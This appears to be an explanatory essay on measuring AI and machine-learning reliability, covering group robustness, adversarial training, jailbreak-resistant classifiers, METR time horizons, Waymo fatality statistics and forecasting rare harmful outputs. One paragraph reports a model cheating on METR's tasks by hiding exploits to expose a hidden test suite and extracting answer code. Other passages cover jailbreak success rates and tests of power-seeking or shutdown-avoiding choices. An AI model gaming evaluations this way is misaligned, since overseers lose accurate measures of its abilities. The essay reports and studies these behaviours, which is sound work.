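The bird example simplifies a real test. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set of 4,795 images, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Only 56 images showed a waterbird on land.

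The researchers compared ordinary training with a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimises the average loss in whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_h\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid G=g\big].$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each batch of images, it raises the weights of the groups with high loss, then adjusts the network mostly to reduce the loss on those groups. The method requires group labels beforehand.

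| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, with a strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, with the same penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |

The ordinary network in the top row has higher average accuracy than the last one, although it misclassifies 40% of the birds in its worst group. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images in the training mix, so a 40% error rate on them lowers average accuracy by less than half a point.

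The groups fare so differently because of the penalty. Without it, both methods fitted every training image, including all 56 waterbirds on land. This left the worst group's training loss close to zero, so group DRO had little to reduce, and the failures appeared only on new images. The penalty made memorising harder, so under ordinary training the network relied on the background, and its worst-group accuracy dropped to 21.3%. With group DRO, the network had to learn a rule that worked for all the groups.

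Methods that train without group labels achieve smaller gains or need the labels at a later stage. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) found in *Just Train Twice* that training on CVaR, the average loss over the worst share of cases, raised worst-group accuracy on the same bird images only from 72.6% to 75.9%. (Their ordinary network did better than Sagawa's because they chose its settings to favour the worst group.) Their own method trains one network, then gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong in a second round of training. This method reached 86.7%, but they still needed group labels on a smaller set of images to choose its settings.

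Once somebody has identified the failing group, fixing the failure can take little retraining. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) retrained only the final layer of an ordinary network on a small set with equal numbers from every group, and worst-group accuracy rose to about 93%. The network had evidently learned what waterbirds look like but was giving the background too much weight. This is encouraging for known failures, but an operator who hasn't noticed a failing group can't build the balanced set that the method requires.

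### Training against an attacker

High average accuracy gives almost no protection against someone who chooses the input. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network might be right 95% of the time. If an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which a person would barely see, accuracy falls to about zero. Accuracy under this attack stays near zero even if the network is right on 99% of unaltered photographs.

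Adversarial training helps by searching for damaging changes and training the network on them. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and Kailkhura, 2024) reported about 74% accuracy under attack and 94% on ordinary images, a 20-point gap after roughly a decade of research on the problem. It projected that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% even with far more computing power. People also scored around 90% on the altered images, because some of the changes make a picture look like something else even to a person. The test therefore accounts for part of the gap, but 74% is still well below human accuracy.

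*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues) describes Redwood Research's 2022 attempt to get extremely high reliability from a language model through adversarial training. One model wrote continuations of stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt. The researchers chose injury as a stand-in for catastrophe because people can usually recognise an injury but can't easily define it.

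Contractors looked for passages describing injuries that the classifier failed to flag, and the researchers added these to its training data. Some contractors wrote attacks by hand. Others used a tool that highlighted the words with the most effect on the classifier's output and suggested replacements. After several rounds, the time needed to find a successful attack rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The classifier did no worse on ordinary text.

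If attackers work at a steady pace, doubling the time they need to find a failure halves their success rate, which is worth 0.3 nines of reliability. The team had aimed for a system that never failed as far as anyone could tell. A few months later, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, they wrote that it "fell well short of that target". Random sampling still turned up injuries that the classifier missed, and adversarial training had not lowered that random failure rate. Some of the remaining misses were egregious. The team did not take this as proof that the approach can't work, since poor training choices could explain the result. But it is good evidence that resistance to the attacks used in training need not carry over to rare failures that arise without an attacker.

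Later filters did much better against attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes classifiers trained on large amounts of synthetic text generated from written rules about what to block. In a test with 10,000 attack prompts, 86% succeeded against an unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one, a gain of about 1.3 nines. The filter refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. In a later public challenge, four participants still got through all eight levels.

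### Fifteen agents, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether recent progress has made language models more dependable. They evaluated 15 models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that the overall reliability score rose only slightly across two years of releases while accuracy climbed.

The researchers tested each model as an agent on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Another team had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so the researchers used only the other 26. They ran each task five times, and then again with reworded instructions, with altered data formats, and with faults such as failed tool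 calls injected 20% of the time. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

| Dimension | What it covers | Change across releases |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result, similar steps and similar cost on repeated runs | Little |
| Robustness | Accuracy after faults, format changes and rewording | Already high for faults and formats, uneven for rewording |
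| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches success | Better calibration, mixed results at spotting individual failures |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how badly | Far fewer violations in the newest models |

The low consistency means that agents often fail on some runs of a task they can do. If each run independently succeeds 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 99.97%, and the chance that all five do is 33%. A developer who can keep the best of five attempts will see a nearly perfect system, while a customer who gets one attempt will see it fail 20% of the time. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The researchers suspect that a larger model has more ways to approach a task and so varies more from run to run.

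However, calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual success rate, improved noticeably, and the most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules. Serious violations were rare, and the most common kind was incorrect charges and refunds. These findings are some evidence that developers can reduce harmful failures as models improve, perhaps by training models to avoid them.

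On τ-bench, all the agents were still severely overconfident, and calibration had improved modestly, and only in the newer Claude models. For most models there, stated confidence did not distinguish the tasks they got right from those they got wrong, so having the agent hand over its least confident cases would have worked no better than picking cases at random. On GAIA, models became better at estimating their overall success rate but not at predicting which tasks they would fail, which an operator relying on abstention needs them to do.

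The small rise in the overall score probably understates progress. The score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and two of the three parts of robustness were already close to their maximum. Consistency also falls when an agent takes the same steps in a different order, even if the customer gets the right refund both times. The score doesn't include the safety gains. Removing the faulty airline tasks improved nearly every model's predictability, because the old answer key had marked some correct, confident answers as wrong.

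The researchers acknowledge other limits. They used two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. Where they could, they turned off deliberate randomness in the models' outputs, which may have made the agents look more reliable than they are in ordinary use. The study also provides little evidence about rare failures. Each model completed five runs of 26 tasks, or 130 runs in total, so a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs would probably not show up.

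Greater capability guarantees reliability only at 100% accuracy, because a model that always succeeds is also consistent. Present agents are well below that level on realistic tasks.

### When better averages carry over

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021), by Miller, Taori and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that improvements in average accuracy do carry over to new conditions. They trained and tested a wide range of image models, comparing each model's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy on data from a shifted source, such as newly collected photographs, satellite images from later years or wildlife cameras in new places. For many of these shifts, the two accuracies fell close to a straight line when plotted against each other. Models that were more accurate on the familiar data were also more accurate on the shifted data, by a predictable amount, whatever their design, training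 time or quantity of training data.

The line appears after a change of scale. With $\Phi^{-1}$ for the function that converts a probability into a position on the normal bell curve,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})\approx c+b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}).$$

For illustration, take a slope $b$ of 1 and an offset $c$ of −0.5:

| Familiar accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Shifted error rate ÷ familiar error rate |
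|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78.3% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 96.6% | 3.4 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 4.8 |

As errors on familiar data fall by a factor of 100, errors on shifted data fall by a factor of 45, so the ratio of shifted to familiar errors grows as the model improves. This result is still much more encouraging than the Waterbirds experiment, and it suggests that $g$, the share of unseen situations a model handles, rises with general ability.

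But accuracy on shifted data is still an average, so a model could move up the line and keep failing on the same tiny group of images. Miller and colleagues also found a much weaker relation for tissue slides from different hospitals and for some artificial distortions of images. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues later found real data sets on which accuracy on shifted data fell as accuracy on familiar data rose. This can happen when models rely more on a shortcut that works on the familiar data but fails on the shifted data.

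Better starting models help even with shortcuts, if developers also address the shortcut. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues used stronger networks, pretrained on large general image collections, and retrained the final layer. Worst-group accuracy on the waterbirds reached 97%. Previously, an average accuracy of 97% had come with a worst-group accuracy of only 60%.

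### Task length at 50% and 80% success

The best-known sign that language models get more reliable as they become more capable is a chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon in the same way. A 50% horizon of two hours means the agent has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the agent usually finishes sooner.

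The curve is a logistic one in the logarithm of task length. With $t$ for human time, $H$ for the 50% horizon and $\beta$ for the steepness, it can be written as

$$\Pr(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{\beta}},\qquad H_{80}=H\times 4^{-1/\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ stays the same from one model to the next, the two horizons grow in proportion. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists recent values from METR's data file. The GPT-5 row comes from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and METR measured its values on an earlier, smaller set of tasks.

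| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
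| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

The ratio between the task lengths a model can handle at 50% and 80% success shows no clear trend, so the gap isn't closing. But the 80% horizon grew about sevenfold in eight months, which means fewer failures at a fixed task length. GPT-5 failed 20% of the time on 25-minute tasks, and by the fitted curve the early Mythos Preview would fail about 5% of the time on the same tasks. As far as the chart shows, this improvement didn't require separate training for the harder fifth of the tasks.

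An 80% success rate is only 0.7 nines. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend but does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Extending the Mythos Preview curve to 99% gives a horizon of about three and a half minutes. If that doubled every four months or so, it would reach an hour in about a year and a half. The curve shouldn't be extended as far as nine nines, where it gives a horizon of less than a millionth of a second.

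*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A small gain in ability can therefore move a horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain. Growth in the 80% horizon since GPT-5 has mostly been above 30 minutes, which makes it more impressive. The extrapolated 99% horizon means very little because it lies in the range where difficulty hardly changes.

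The failures are also less random than one might infer from the curve. On tasks of roughly one and a half to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest. An operator who knew which tasks it always failed could avoid assigning them to the agent, and its success rate on the remaining tasks would be much higher than 50%.

The test no longer measures the strongest models reliably. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, The Decoder reported, and METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. Results also now depend more on choices in the analysis. METR (2026) found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

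OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not get a usable estimate of its 50% time horizon. METR (2026) reported that the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite, and extracted source code that contained the expected answer. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. The estimate is about 11 hours if those attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes, and METR trusts none of these figures. A more capable model can fail in ways a weaker one couldn't, and a carelessly computed average may count those failures as successes.

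METR's newest results, from longer and more open-ended tasks, appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse where success is hard to check automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff found none of the new AI evaluations the models designed useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

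Real work includes more tasks of that sort. Hong (2026) tried six models on work from the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own internal use. The chart implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. By Naam's comparison, the companies' figures imply a horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

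A gap that large probably has more than one cause. Impossible tasks, which Naam lists among the objections he has received, could be a major one. If more than a fifth of what employees ask for can't be done, or is too vague for anyone to do, no model can reach 80% on tasks of any length, however reliable it is on the rest. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so they don't include such requests. An 80% horizon measured on them therefore doesn't show how often an agent will fail on an employer's everyday requests.

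## Whether a rare failure rate can be known before deployment

A company might build a system that fails once in a billion uses and still have no way to prove it. People who want near-perfect reliability before deployment also need evidence of it, which may be harder to get than the reliability itself. People who would deploy a machine once it does less harm than human workers need evidence too, but their standard is easier to test.

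### The rule of three

If an evaluator runs a system $n$ times and sees no failures, the failure rate may still be above zero, because a rare failure could easily be missing from the sample. To find out how high the rate could plausibly be, she looks for the rate that would make such a clean record unlikely. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

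$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than about 1%, meaning that a system with a higher rate would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1% need not be 95%, because it also depends on what she had reason to believe before the test.

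To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below $p$, a tester needs about $3/p$ runs without a failure, so showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many runs. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about $4.7/p$, and if two fail, to about $6.3/p$. The rule also assumes that the system doesn't change and that the test conditions match those in use, so a million failure-free miles in dry weather don't establish a limit on a car's failure rate in snow.

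### 275 million miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. They used a human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

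Detecting a modest improvement takes far longer, because the evaluator has to distinguish two similar rates. The table uses the current human rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. It gives the distance the cars would have to drive to have at least an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that they are safer than human drivers by any amount.

| True reduction in deaths | Miles needed |
|---|---|
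| 80% | 570 million |
| 50% | 1.8 billion |
| 20% | 13 billion |

(Kalra and Paddock's approximation gave about 11 billion miles for a 20% reduction.)

They concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and that regulators should write rules they can adapt as evidence comes in. Ray Dillinger, commenting on a post by Schneier that quotes the first conclusion, found the mileage objection laughable. He expected driverless cars to cover a billion miles within a year or two, and eventually a billion a day.

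Kalra and Paddock and Dillinger are both partly right, because Kalra and Paddock were writing about evidence before release and Dillinger was thinking of cars already in service. Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles between April and June 2026. At that pace, 13 billion miles would take more than 60 years. But Americans drive that far in about a day and a half, so robotaxis would take under five months if they did 1% of the country's driving. The death rate of a slightly safer car is therefore almost impossible to establish before wide deployment and fairly easy to establish afterwards. This is a serious problem for anyone who insists on proof first, and it strengthens the earlier case for expanding in stages.

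### Deaths in Waymo's first 271 million driverless miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. At today's human death rate, the rule of three requires 272 million miles without a death to show that the cars are no deadlier than the average driver. Waymo would have almost reached that total if nobody had died in a crash involving one of its cars.

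But people have died in such crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a 27-year-old died, according to the incident-tracking website Humanoid Liability. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park. The collision threw him into the path of another car, and he died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). A third person died in August 2026, after the June cut-off, when a car in Dallas hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

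Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths, so two is a minimum for the period through June. The conclusions one can draw from the mileage depend heavily on which deaths one counts.

| Deaths counted in 271.3 million miles | Deaths per 100 million miles | 95% upper bound | Total miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.75 | 431 million |
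| 2 | 0.74 | 2.32 | 572 million |
| 3 | 1.11 | 2.86 | 705 million |

The last column assumes no further deaths. Two deaths are weak evidence about whether the fleet is safer than human drivers. The best estimate of its death rate is a third below the human rate, but the true rate could plausibly be twice the human rate. Human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over the same distance, and a fleet with the same death rate would have two or fewer 43% of the time.

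A fair comparison has to include both deaths, even though another driver or rider ran into the Waymo from behind, because the human figure includes deaths that the other driver caused. It also has to use the same unit for both. The national rate counts each death once and divides by the miles of all vehicles, whereas a count for Waymo includes every fatal crash that one of its cars was in. Waymo illustrates the difference with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed after 100. On the measure that fits Waymo's data, the human rate is therefore somewhat above 1.10, which makes Waymo's record look better than it does in the table. The company also advises against using a national average, because crash rates differ so much between places.

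Deaths may not have fallen as far as serious injuries. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers have on similar streets. If its cars had cut deaths alone by 95% from the national rate, the expected number of deaths in 271 million miles would be 0.15, and the chance of two or more would be about 1%. Either Waymo was unlucky or deaths have fallen by less than serious injuries. The second explanation is plausible, since a car waiting at a red light can do little about someone who hits it at 95 miles per hour. The injury record makes it likely that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers, but it doesn't show by how much.

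Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a statistical test on deaths. It has published human benchmarks for fatal crashes and plans to compare its own record with them once it has driven enough.

### How software updates weaken old evidence

Bryan Reimer's worry that Waymo's past miles may not apply to its current cars is statistically justified. Strictly, the rule of three applies only to miles driven by the version now on the road, because an update can introduce a fault that the earlier miles could not have revealed.

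Waymo's figures for each city add up to about 170.7 million miles by the end of December 2025, and the company reported a total of 220.6 million by the end of March 2026. If an important update had gone out on 1 April, the new version would have driven 50.7 million miles by the end of June. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be 5.9 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. To reach 272 million miles, the company would have to drive that version for about 16 months without a death or another important change. Few companies would leave known faults unrepaired for that long to keep a statistic valid, and it would be wrong to ask them to.

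Discarding all the old miles is too harsh, though, since most updates leave most of the software alone. An evaluator could give each old mile a partial weight $w$:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=n_{\text{new}}+w\,n_{\text{old}}.$$

At a weight of one half, the example gives 161 million effective miles and an upper bound of 1.9. But the weight is a judgement about how much the new version resembles the old one, and road data can't confirm that judgement soon enough to be useful.

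Waymo pools the miles driven by all its versions, explaining that splitting them into smaller groups would reduce statistical power. It notes that studies of emergency braking often combine systems from several manufacturers for the same reason. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how Waymo's cars have affected safety so far, but it is less suitable for deciding whether to release the next version. Waymo makes that decision through a separate process with its own tests and acceptance criteria.

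### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's target for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours, is much harder to test than a human driver's death rate. By the rule of three, a test would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need 342 years. A fleet of a hundred aircraft flies only about ten million hours in its working life, so even a perfect service record would provide only 1/300 of the hours needed.

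Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about software in 1993. They also examined reliability growth models, which track how failures become less frequent as engineers fix bugs and project the trend forward. These models did not solve the problem because they require data on failures, which would be thousands of years apart near the target rate. Redundant software did not solve it either, given their objection, described earlier, that no feasible test can show that the copies fail independently.

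In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a failure-free test should lead someone to expect. Take an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every rate as equally plausible. After $t$ hours without a failure, the chance that the system runs for another $s$ hours without one is

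$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

With $s=t$, this is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running for the next 1,000 without one. A 99% chance of getting through a fleet's ten million hours would first require 990 million hours without a failure.

Both papers concluded that nobody can demonstrate by testing that software is ultra-reliable, but neither claimed that such software can't exist. Littlewood and Strigini thought that engineers should design with the limits of testing in mind.

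One way to do so is to require less of the software. In the earlier example of a monitor and a fallback around a fallible model, a target of one accident in ten million hours allowed the model one dangerous output in about 110,000 hours. Showing that the model meets this rate takes 330,000 hours without a dangerous output, which a thousand vehicles can drive in two weeks. The same vehicles would need more than three years to test the whole system directly. But the shorter test is enough only if the layers fail independently, and Butler and Finelli's objection applies again to that assumption.

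### Prior evidence

Before testing a system, engineers already know how they built it, how its predecessors performed and how it did in simulation. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with test results. The method starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, based on what is already known, and updates those probabilities as the tests proceed.

Suppose the evidence so far gives a 90% chance that a car causes deaths at a tenth of the human rate and a 10% chance that it causes them at twice the human rate. The car then drives 100 million miles without a death. A safe car would do this 90% of the time and a dangerous one 11% of the time, so the probability that the car is dangerous falls from 10% to 1.4%. Without the earlier evidence, the same 100 million miles would not rule out a rate nearly three times the human one.

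The same method adds almost no confidence at the level of reliability aviation requires. If there is a 90% chance that a flight control program fails on average once in a billion hours and a 10% chance that it fails once in ten million, it will almost certainly pass a 10,000-hour test in either case. Passing lowers the probability of the higher failure rate only from 10% to 9.99%, so almost all the confidence people have after the test comes from what they believed before it. Littlewood and Strigini made this point too. Combining different kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not by enough.

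Driverless cars are a middle case, in which prior evidence can make a difference but people can reasonably disagree about how strong it is. A regulator who starts with a 50% chance that the car is dangerous would still put that chance at 11% after the same 100 million miles. The fault-tree study by Dong and colleagues followed an earlier proposal, by some of the same researchers, to use a Bayesian method of this sort for driverless cars. The later study was partly an attempt to supply the prior evidence by measuring the reliability of the learned components.

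### Simulation and formal verification

Engineers can simulate rare events as often as they like. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash in which it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of those in which it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars do not repeat the mistakes that kill people now, such as speeding and drink-driving. But the sample included only crashes that human drivers had, so the study could not reveal kinds of crash that only a machine would cause.

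Since February 2026 Waymo has also used a generative model to create scenes that its cars rarely or never encounter, including tornadoes and elephants. Such scenes can expose a fault before anybody gets hurt. Estimating a failure rate from them is harder, because an engineer has to know how often each scene occurs on real roads and whether the car would behave the same way there. A billion simulated miles in which the traffic lights always work would not have shown how a fleet behaves in a citywide power cut.

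Formal verification uses a program to search for a mathematical proof that no input in some region can make the model fail. The proof might show, for example, that no change smaller than a certain size can alter the label the model gives a photograph. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs without sampling any of them, so in principle it could support far stronger claims than testing can.

This has been of limited use for large neural networks so far. Dong and colleagues note that the exact methods do not scale well with the size of the model or the number of inputs, such as the pixels in an image. The methods also give only a yes-or-no answer, so a photograph for which one possible change in a trillion is damaging gets the same result as one for which one in ten is. A proof about images close to one photograph does not cover a different photograph that the camera takes tomorrow. To prove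 something about every pedestrian, an engineer would first have to define mathematically what counts as a pedestrian.

Dong and colleagues therefore estimate a probability. They divide the possible inputs into small regions, estimate the share $m_i$ of each region that the model misclassifies, and weight it by the share $w_i$ of real use that falls there:

$$\Pr(\text{misclassification})=\sum_i w_i\,m_i.$$

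If 99.9% of use falls in regions with an error rate of one in 100,000, and 0.1% in a difficult region with an error rate of one in 100, the overall error rate is two in 100,000. If the difficult region accounts for 1% of use instead, the overall rate is more than five times as high. The method uses the available evidence well, but its result depends on how often rare inputs occur, which is usually what engineers know least about.

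### Forecasting from near misses

Developers of language models have an advantage over carmakers because they can put the same query to a model thousands of times and can often read the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. A query that produced a harmless reply may have had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful one. A simple count of failures leaves out the information in such near misses.

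Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used near misses to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. Their method begins with the probability $p$ that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, which they convert to a score that rises with $p$:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p).$$

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, implies that for a broad class of distributions the logarithm of $S$ is close to a straight line among the highest scores:

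$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. For a deployment of $n$ queries, they find the score that one query in $n$ should exceed, by setting $S=1/n$, and convert it back to a probability:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

If we write $p$ as $10^{-x}$, the exponent $x$ shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented example, the fitted line passes through $x=8$ for the riskiest query in 100 and $x=6$ for the riskiest in 1,000, so the factor is 0.75.

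| Number of queries | Exponent $x$ | Chance that the riskiest query produces harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (within the test) | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (the whole test) | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |
| 1 billion | 1.1 | 1 in 12 |

Running each of the 1,000 test queries once would have less than a 0.1% chance of producing any harmful output, so an ordinary evaluation would almost certainly find no failures. But according to the forecast, a deployment of a billion queries would probably include one with about a one-in-twelve chance of producing harmful output each time it is run.

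The example also shows how sensitive the method is to chance. If the riskiest test query had happened to come out at $x=6.5$ instead of 6, about a threefold difference in probability, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be eight times lower.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers made forecasts from as few as 100 of these queries and compared the forecasts with the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and the base models from which Anthropic had trained them.

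On average, the forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was off by a factor of about 250. The researchers also report that 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, which is too far to be useful. Larger tests improved accuracy, and with 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten.

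Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, because they make a system look safer than it is. The line-fitting method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell curve's were too low 72% of the time.

These errors concern the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computation but is an artificial measure. For full answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a key ingredient or step, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. The method was also tested with no attacker present. A model was given different roles, such as sales assistant or medical adviser, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average. It was off by 14 points for questions where no role in the test had made the bad choice likely, which are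 the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

Tiny chances of serious harm can add up over many queries, even if no single query is especially risky. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in a whole deployment. Their forecasts from 1,000 test queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. That is a large error for a safety certificate, but a developer may still be able to use such a forecast to judge whether to expect roughly one failure a year or thousands a day.

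### Sampling from an unsafe copy

The forecast needs a probability for each test query, and measuring a small one by brute force takes many samples. If a model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 tries, 500 tries have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a method that needs fewer samples because it uses importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. The researchers make an altered copy of the model that misbehaves often, sample from the copy, and then correct the estimate for the alteration.

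To make the copy, they compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, take the average difference, and add it back in while the model writes. They keep the copy close to the original by blending the two models' predictions or by altering only the first few words of each answer. An answer $x_i$ then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it, compared with the copy. With $h(x_i)=1$ for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, the estimate from $k$ answers is

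$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{copy}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose the copy gives a harmful answer half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. Of 500 samples from the copy, about 250 are harmful, and each gets a weight of 1/5,000. The original's estimated rate of harmful answers is therefore 250/5,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000. In practice, the weights vary between answers, and a few large ones can make the estimate noisy, so the researchers search for the alteration that keeps the noise low.

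Tests of the method used five small open models and 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the models' training. The method's estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. In the brute-force test, which sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

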